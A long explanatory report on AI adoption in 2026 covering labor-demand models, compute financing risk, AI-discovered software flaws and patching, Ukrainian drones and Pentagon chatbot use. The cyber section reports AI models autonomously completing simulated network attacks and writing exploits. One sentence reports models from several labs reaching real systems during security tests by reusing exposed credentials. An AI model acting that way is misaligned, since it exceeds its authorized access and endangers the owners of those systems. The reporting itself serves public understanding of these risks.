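Events in 2026 have differed from Citrini's scenario in one respect. Software shares in general recovered, whereas the scenario had the shares of threatened companies down by 40% to 60%. Unemployment of 4.0% in November is not evidence against the scenario, because Citrini didn't expect jobless claims to surge until the third quarter of 2027.

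### A formal model of the spiral

In March, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* modeled a very similar chain of events mathematically. In the model, either people or AI can do each task, and AI improves at a constant yearly rate. The share of the tasks AI can do that firms automate follows a logistic curve that levels off at 80%. At the assumed speed, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in about 2.2 years, roughly half the time hybrid corn took in Iowa. The model therefore assumes a sudden catch-up and traces what would follow.

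Its central equation describes the labor share, s, which is the part of national income that goes to workers:

yearly change in s = −d·f − β·π + ρ

The first term is direct replacement by AI, where d is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated and f is how strongly AI replaces labor. In the second term, π is the shortfall in sales as a share of what firms expected, and β is how strongly firms respond by automating more. The last term, ρ, is new work for people.

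The loop runs through consumer spending. Workers in the model spend 85 cents of each dollar of income, and owners of capital spend only 15 cents. Consumption as a share of output is therefore

0.85s + 0.15(1 − s)

At the 2024 labor share of 56%, consumption is 54% of output. If the labor share falls to 46%, as in Citrini's scenario for 2028, consumption falls to 47%, a drop of about 13%. Firms then sell less than they expected, cut costs by automating more, and reduce wages further. By the paper's own account, however, owners of capital actually spend about 30 to 40 cents of each dollar they receive. At 35 cents, the same fall in the labor share lowers consumption by only 8%.

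The model has three possible outcomes. If new work appears faster than AI replaces old work, the labor share does not fall. If replacement is somewhat faster, the share falls to a lower level and stops there. In the third, explosive outcome, AI improves faster than a certain threshold, and each fall in demand causes so much further automation that the labor share heads toward zero unless the government intervenes. The threshold is higher when more new work appears and lower when firms respond more strongly to weak sales.

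The paper's own numbers make the explosive outcome hard to reach. Without new work, the threshold is

((1 − βc) / βc) × f′

where c is the 85 cents that workers spend and f′ is how much replacement speeds up when AI improves faster. With β at 0.30 and f′ at 0.15, the threshold is about 0.44, or 44% improvement a year. The paper's most extreme simulation uses 40%, so by its own formula the loop should die out, although the paper presents this case as explosive. The short proof has a problem as well. In its stability equation, a stronger response to weak sales makes the labor share more stable, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.

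The simulations still give a rough guide to the size of the effect. In them, if AI improves by 20% a year and the government does nothing, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007–2009. The paper also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly varied assumptions. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That share depends on which assumptions the paper allowed and how often it drew each one, so it should not be read as a 14% chance of a crisis.

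The outcome also depends heavily on how quickly governments respond. In the 20% case, the labor share stays above 40% if large payments to households begin within six months, but falls by over 40% if the payments are smaller and start after more than two years. The paper estimates that new payments take one to three years to set up, and retraining programs three to ten. A catch-up with a 10–90 time of about two years could be nearly over before most of this help arrived.

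### Loans to software companies and their customers

Unlike shareholders, who accept that prices move, lenders expect to be repaid in full. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, held more than $2.5 trillion worldwide by 2024, and part of that money financed purchases of software companies. American life insurers held an estimated $600 billion to $800 billion of private credit and similar assets.

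Losses on software loans alone would probably be manageable. If a fund has a tenth of its money in such loans, a quarter of them default and the fund recovers half of what those borrowers owe, it loses 1.25% of its assets. The danger is greater if the fund's own investors have borrowed heavily or if many funds have to sell at once. Private funds also report the value of their loans 60 to 90 days late and often estimate it from models, so outsiders may learn of losses only after public markets have fallen. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* points out that these weaknesses predate AI and that higher interest rates could expose them too.

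Mortgages are a much larger market, and household defaults can rise faster than incomes fall. The paper estimates the yearly chance of default as

Φ(−ln(r) / σ)

where r is the borrower's income divided by debt payments, σ measures how much income varies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.20, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the payments has a 2% chance of default. Losing a fifth of that income raises the chance to 18%, and losing three-tenths raises it to 40%.

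A few such borrowers would not endanger a bank. A crisis would require permanent income losses that affect many borrowers at once and leave them unable to renegotiate their loans. Staggered adoption would make simultaneous losses less likely, since different occupations would lose income in different years.

### If the revenue comes a year late

In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel the numerical example behind his warning that a one-year delay could bankrupt Anthropic. If Anthropic's annual revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would rise from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion at the end of that year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

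To match that forecast, Anthropic might commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing power for five years, $5 trillion in total. Amodei said the company would then go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the last tenfold rise came a year late, revenue would still be $100 billion.

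Anthropic's growth since then supports his caution. If its revenue kept growing at the pace it had between July and October, it would reach roughly $230 billion a year at the end of 2027. A company that had ordered $1 trillion of computing a year would be heading for financial ruin despite growing that fast.

Amodei also gave a simplified example of how profit depends on forecasting demand. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, so the company makes $50 billion. If customers buy only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion. If customers want more than the company expected, it has to take computing power from research or turn some of them down.

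The same risk applies to the whole industry. Amodei estimated that AI companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. To cover that cost, customers would have to spend the equivalent of 6% to 9% of the world's wages on AI.

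### The Bank of England's warning

Much of the money for data centers now comes from borrowing. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

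Bonds are only part of what these companies may have to pay. When the Bank of England added leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, the total came to slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses and may never have to pay out on some of the guarantees, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

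The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

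Investors had already changed their minds several times since July about how much AI companies would earn, and this had made markets more volatile. So far, trouble in one market has had only limited effects on others, and the British financial system has held up well. But the Bank also noted that higher interest rates were straining some households and governments, which would leave them less able to cope if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

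### Losses from a catch-up that is too fast or too slow

Many of the same institutions could lose money either way:

| Who is exposed | Catch-up too fast | Catch-up too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and private credit funds | Software companies lose customers and default | Data-center operators cannot repay their loans |
| Mortgage lenders | Well-paid borrowers lose their incomes | Job losses are mostly in construction and technology |
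| Hyperscalers and their bondholders | A slump reduces customers' spending | Data centers earn too little to cover debt and leases |
| AI companies | They lack the computing power to serve everyone | Their computing bills exceed their revenue |
| Ordinary shareholders | Software and consumer shares fall | AI and chip shares fall |

An insurer that holds both software loans and data-center bonds has some protection, because a fast catch-up in AI adoption hurts the loans but helps the bonds. That protection fails if AI spreads quickly but its price collapses and customers don't increase their use enough to make up for the lower price. AI could then replace enough office workers to ruin software companies while bringing in too little revenue to pay for the data centers.

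## AI that finds software flaws, and the rush to patch

Most important software contains security flaws that nobody has found yet. In 2026 AI made them much easier to find. Between early April and late May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Much of this hacking ability was new, so this is only partly a case of deployment overhang. But the damage depends largely on how quickly organizations repair their systems, and many are slow.

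### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model for general use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. It also wrote many exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system).

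Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. In June, it began adding about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

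On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

### Tests from April to December

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by themselves. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within a month, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack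 tests*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Attacks completed |
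|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

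AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected models to fail it for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

These tests were easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

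The jump from no successes to only successes may also exaggerate the improvement, because gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. An agent doing several office tasks in a row can quite suddenly become useful for the same reason. If a model cannot retry a failed step, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 32-step attack from 3% to 72%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a more moderate gain on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the most difficult category.

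### Why repairs fell behind

After someone finds a flaw, people have to confirm that it is real, write a patch (an update that repairs it) and get users to install the patch. AI made the finding cheap, but human attention still limits the rest. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic published these figures on May 22:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
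| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to the projects unchecked, at the maintainers' request. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

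The number of patches was low partly because most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and finders customarily give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But if the share of findings that people confirmed holds for the rest, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If maintainers fixed 75 a month, they would need more than four years to fix them all.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

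A simple formula shows why slow repairs become more dangerous as finding flaws gets cheaper. If attackers have a constant chance λ of finding a given flaw each day, and users install the repair after T days, the chance that attackers find it first is

1 − e^(−λT)

With λ at 0.1% a day and a repair time of 60 days, attackers find about 6% of flaws before defenders repair them. If AI raises λ to 1% a day, attackers find about 45%. Defenders would then have to finish repairs in six days to bring the share back to 6%.

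Publishing a patch can also shorten the time available, because attackers can study it to learn which flaw it fixes. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to do this.

### How big the jump was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the public evidence on Mythos Preview, including about fifteen security benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws that someone has already found. On the combined index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

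The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more to find flaws, with Anthropic covering much of the cost, and they might have found many of the same flaws with older models.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. But Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests the newer model helped, unless Mozilla simply searched much harder the second time.

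Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check reports, and their time was the scarcest resource.

### The PHP emergency and the official response

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defense within months. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, expressed similar concern, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Banks were also using the new models. At one Glasswing partner, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

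The largest emergency came in October, when researchers using OpenAI's technology found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on. PHP's developers released patches on October 21. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reported that the American cybersecurity agency CISA told organizations to list all their PHP systems and patch them immediately, starting with those connected to the internet. Governments and companies worked through the night, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), and some took their websites offline, according to Scribner's *Black October* (2026).

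AT&T could convert one city at a time to dial telephones and give its operators years of notice. PHP's users all had to patch at once, because attackers could use the patches to find the flaws. Shared software can therefore force organizations to adjust suddenly, even when they differ greatly in other ways.

Officials now want organizations to routinely patch much faster. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organizations can do this everywhere. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organizations with old weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

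### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, a string of technical failures hit large American organizations. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The organizations gave different explanations:

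- Microsoft traced the failure of its email and office tools partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI was not the cause.
- A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- JPMorgan Chase said a software bug had delayed customers' transactions.
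- Apple said an internal update had interrupted its App Store and other services.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) said a network for classified messages had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

Only the NSA's outage has a reported connection with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. If Clayton is right, patching caused the outage and no attacker was involved. Such failures will probably become more common if organizations have less time to test patches.

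Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press in late November. It was unclear who was responsible, and nothing ties the breach to the outages.

### New ability and old weaknesses

Much of the change in 2026 came from new AI abilities rather than existing ones that had gone unused. No model before Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

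The search for flaws is closer to a true overhang. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. If earlier models could have found many of the flaws that organizations recorded in April and May, part of the spike came from defenders finally using AI at scale. The delay was probably about a year, because no model could complete AISI's expert-level security tasks before April 2025. A better model and free use of it together triggered the catch-up.

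The speed of this catch-up is hard to compare with earlier cases because nobody knows how many flaws remain, so a 10–90 time cannot be calculated. The steepest recorded change is the rise in serious flaws at the 21 organizations, to about 3.6 times the 2025 level within two months. So far, much of the burden has fallen on maintainers and technical staff, and on people who could not use the services that went offline.

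Attackers were also slow to adopt AI. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of flaws found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

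The attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download, with software made for testing defenses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the NCSC said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the overhang argument better than the Zero Energy results do, because attackers took up existing abilities once those became easy and cheap to use.

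Defenders may find it harder to catch up. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations.

### Did restricted access soften the shock?

Project Glasswing gave defenders a short head start. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, although Epoch AI judged that the version Glasswing partners used was much better at exploiting flaws. The developers of both models could put safeguards on them. An open model is harder to control because users can remove its safeguards.

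In July AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match such a large jump. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in July.

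Restricting customers' access did not remove every danger either. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

No one can say how many attacks the restriction prevented. GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, perhaps because its safeguards worked or because the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. The best evidence in Glasswing's favor is that partners such as Mozilla fixed a large number of flaws before models of this class were generally available. Smaller organizations benefited only if they installed the resulting updates.

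The head start also left important software unrepaired. More than six months after Glasswing began, PHP still had two critical flaws. Glasswing let some large software makers spread their repairs over the spring and summer, but many PHP users had to patch overnight.

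## Military adoption under rivalry: drones and AI

Armed forces have strong reasons to use a new technology before their enemies do, but rivalry alone did not start either of two recent surges in adoption. Ukraine had fought with small drones for about eight years before it began building them in large numbers, as artillery shells ran short. The US Defense Department justifies its AI drive by competition with China, but a million of its staff started using a chatbot within a month mainly because the department had finally given them one.

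### Two theories of who adopts

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to adopt an innovation, armed forces need both the money to buy or build it and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. States that lack either can seek allies or a way to counter the innovation.

If a weapon is cheap and troops can use it without much reorganization, both sides should get it quickly and neither should hold a lasting lead. Power is more likely to shift suddenly when both sides can afford an innovation but only one manages to reorganize its forces to use it.

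Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which improve for decades and have uses almost everywhere. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argued that countries gain power by spreading such a technology through the whole economy, often over four or five decades. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and launched Sputnik but failed to spread computers widely, and its productivity stagnated.

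In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this to armed forces. Russia's military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it could not exploit electrical technology as fully as Britain did because Russia generated too little electricity. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. On this theory, AI should shift military power slowly and in favor of countries with a strong AI industry. Ding and Dafoe reject the view, which they attribute partly to Horowitz, that weaker powers catch up quickly because private companies develop such technologies and copying them is cheap.

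### Small drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces began using drones in 2014 to watch the enemy and direct artillery, and by 2015 were also dropping explosives from them, according to *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW. The most important type since 2023 has been the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches video from an onboard camera and crashes the drone, loaded with explosives, into the target. Hobbyists already raced FPV drones, so the basic technology was on the market.

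| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 (small workshops) | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | not comparable |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.8 times |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 1.8 times |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | 1.8 times |

The figure for 2022 comes from the Kyiv Post and the others from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). TechRadar reports that independent analysts expect only 5 to 6 million drones in 2026.

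Much of the jump in Ukraine's drone production in 2023 was a switch from imported drones to cheap homemade ones. Forces News cites an estimate from RUSI, a British research institute, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in the second year of the invasion. At that rate, everything the workshops made in 2022 would have lasted about two weeks, so Ukraine must have relied mainly on imports. The value of the industry's sales rose by only two-thirds in 2023, according to OSW.

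A shortage of artillery shells sped up Ukraine's adoption of FPV drones. In the second half of 2023, European countries failed to deliver the shells they had promised, and American military aid then stalled in Congress until well into 2024. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, also describes FPV drones as a response to the shell shortage. The rivalry was not new, since Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, but now Ukraine was running out of its usual weapon and had a cheap substitute.

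### New units, suppliers and pilots

Ukrainian brigades formed their first drone assault companies in early 2023, and in June 2024 Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. Some commanders resisted even then. OSW reports that the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, underestimated drones and blocked plans by the new branch's first head. In February 2025 Ukraine brought its five best drone units together to create a strip 10 to 15 kilometers deep in which drones would attack anything that moved.

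*Evolution Not Revolution* (Pettyjohn, 2024) describes how volunteers made up for what the army did not supply by raising money, assembling drones in home workshops and setting up training courses. Training mattered because a pilot has to steer a fast drone into a weak point on an armored vehicle. New company registrations in the industry rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024.

Ukraine adopted drones quickly, but by 2025 its drone forces were using more than 250 models of uneven quality. The government began requiring certificates in December 2024, which slowed deliveries and created opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 the government launched a website where brigades in the most important sectors could order FPV drones directly from suppliers.

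Supply still limited how many drones brigades could use. OSW estimated that a brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month, but a typical brigade used only several hundred. Between 60% and 80% of FPV strikes failed to destroy their target, so each success took 2.5 to 5 drones on average. Deliveries have since grown, and Ukraine's defense minister said the army would receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

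### How much of the damage drones do

OSW attributes 70% to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes 60% to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to them. Ukraine's security council says FPV drones alone cause 60% of Russian losses.

None of these figures is a neutral count. The security council belongs to one of the two sides, and OSW relies on press reports, one of them quoting a French general. Pettyjohn warns that videos are a poor check because both armies publish their successes and leave out most failures. It is also often unclear which weapon to credit, since a drone may disable a tank that artillery then destroys, or find a target for a gun to hit.

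Drones have changed how both armies fight, since tanks and artillery now stay several kilometers behind the front line. In early 2024 Pettyjohn judged the change evolutionary, because artillery still decided most battles and neither side had gained a decisive edge. Ukraine has since increased drone production several times over, so her judgment about artillery may be out of date. In late 2025 OSW still expected drones to complement conventional weapons, not replace them.

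### How quickly each side copied the other

Russia copied FPV drones within months. Only a few FPV attacks took place in 2022, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*, and Military Times (2024) reports that Ukraine introduced the drones in spring 2023. Russian troops were using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive that summer. Russia also jammed the radio links between pilots and drones. By one estimate, jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones the two sides used in 2024.

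Russia led the next important change, the use of drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. These drones cannot be jammed, because the signal travels through the cable. Ukraine had such drones in 2023 but dropped the idea in favor of AI guidance, which was still not ready for wide use two years later. Russia sent its first fiber-optic drones to the front in summer 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025. Ukrainian units received theirs in April 2025, eight to ten months after Russia's first use.

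By then the drones had helped push Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. The Institute for the Study of War found that drone strikes on Ukrainian supply roads also helped Russian troops advance rapidly toward the city of Pokrovsk in summer 2025.

Organization has been harder to copy than equipment. The Atlantic Council argues that Ukraine needs to learn from Rubicon, a well-funded Russian drone force, by training more pilots and sharing front-line experience more systematically. This fits Horowitz's theory. Both armies could afford the drones, so neither was the only one to have them for long, but the side that organized its pilots better could hold an advantage for longer.

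Ding and Dafoe's emphasis on industry needs adjusting here, because the industry that mattered most was in a third country, China. It made 98% of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and about 90% of the fiber-optic cable on the market. Russia also depends on Chinese parts, according to Meduza (2025). Two armies that buy from the same suppliers can copy each other more easily than two that each rely on their own industry.

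| Fact | Small drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Length of the lag | About eight years, from dropping explosives in 2015 to mass production in 2023 |
| Trigger | Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, then the shell shortage of 2023 |
| 10–90 time | Cannot be established, because use is still growing and nobody knows its final level |
| Largest yearly change | Cannot be established. If FPV drones went from almost none of Russia's losses in early 2023 to 60% in January 2026, the average was about 20 points a year |
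| Who bore the cost | Soldiers on both sides, civilians near the front, and the volunteers and taxpayers who paid for the drones |

### Chatbots at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department caused part of its own overhang. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, says it had long used too little AI. Many employees used chatbots at home, but at work the rules were unclear and they didn't know where to find an approved one. On December 9, 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its roughly 3 million staff access to Google's Gemini.

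| Date | Reported users | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 80,000 | 3% |
| A week after the launch | 500,000 | 17% |
| A month after the launch | 1 million | 33% |
| Late April 2026 | 1.2 to 1.3 million | 40–43% |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | 50% |
| Early July 2026 | almost 1.7 million | 56% |
| September 2026 | more than 2 million in one week | 67% |

The figures come from DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) and *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026); Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026); Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026); and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

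The share of staff using AI rose by about 30 percentage points in the first month, more than hybrid corn gained in Iowa in its fastest year. The closest parallel is telehealth in 2020, when Medicare lifted its restrictions on a service that many people already knew how to use.

Use per person is much less impressive. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in late May that 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts in the five and a half months since the launch. That is about 44 prompts each, or one every four days. It is also about 350,000 prompts a day, so no more than 350,000 people can have used the site on an average day. Yet in June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. Two weeks later, CDAO (2026), the department's AI office, said only that 1.6 million people "have used" the site.

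Staff had also built more than 100,000 AI agents by April, but by late May they had run agents about 870,000 times, an average of fewer than nine runs per agent. Many of the agents were probably experiments.

Most of the reported uses are office work. Michael said a yearly report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, does not expect "cold, hard metrics" of the gains, which he compares to those from replacing typewriters with PCs. PCs, however, took years to raise productivity. Glassman also noted that many of the department's employees are mechanics, who have less use for a chatbot.

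### Orders to move faster

On January 9, 2026, a month after the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo, from the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, set tight deadlines:

- Seven leading projects, from drone swarms to AI agents for planning campaigns, had to give demonstrations within six months.
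- Each service and command had 30 days to name at least three more projects.
- Staff had to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials who refused the AI office's requests for data had to justify this within seven days.

These orders cannot explain the first million users, who joined before the memo could have had much effect. However, the department had encouraged staff to use the site from the start.

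The department has missed the 30-day target at least once. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro to commercial customers in February, and GenAI.mil's users got the full version eight weeks later, after trying a preview. ChatGPT took longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it for the site on February 9. In June it was expected in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026), but staff got access only on August 31.

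The Pentagon never added Anthropic's Claude to its enterprise generative AI portal. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and then ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's products (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

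Physical capacity limits the more ambitious uses. Classified work needs data centers cut off from outside networks, so the department cannot simply rent more space from commercial cloud companies. It has asked Congress for close to $30 billion for AI computing in the 2027 budget year.

Hegseth acknowledges in his memo that the department has to redesign its routines as if AI had existed from the beginning, not just add AI to them. Factory owners faced the same task when they moved from line shafts to unit drive. If Ding is right, redesigning how an army fights will take far longer than the weeks it took to give people a chatbot.

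American officials often cite China as the reason for haste, but they mostly describe its civilian strengths. Michael says China has plenty of electricity and faces no local resistance to data centers, though it lacks the best chips. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, points to the Chinese government's control over its technology companies. Neither point shows how widely or how well Chinese troops use AI. Ding thinks China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it, which would make a sudden Chinese lead less likely.

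### Could one side gain a lead by integrating first?

Fiber-optic drones are the best evidence that even a short lead in adoption can matter in a war. Russia's lead lasted less than a year, but that was long enough to help it take territory. A lead in AI could last longer if it came from better training and planning, which an enemy cannot copy by taking apart a captured machine.

On the other hand, each side in Ukraine matched the other's drones before either could win the war with them. Commercial AI models should be at least as easy to match as drones, since several companies sell models of similar ability. A state at peace would also have more time to respond than Ukraine had. The danger is greatest when a war begins soon after one side has reorganized and before the other has noticed.

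### Could fear make both sides field systems too early?

Competitive panic between states works differently from panic between firms, because a state that falls behind may lose a war and not just customers. A simple example shows how it could trap two rivals. Suppose that being first gives a state a lead worth 3 points and costs its rival 3, while skipping tests costs a state 2 points in accidents. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead. The first state's results are then:

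| | Rival tests first | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| State tests first | 0 | −3 |
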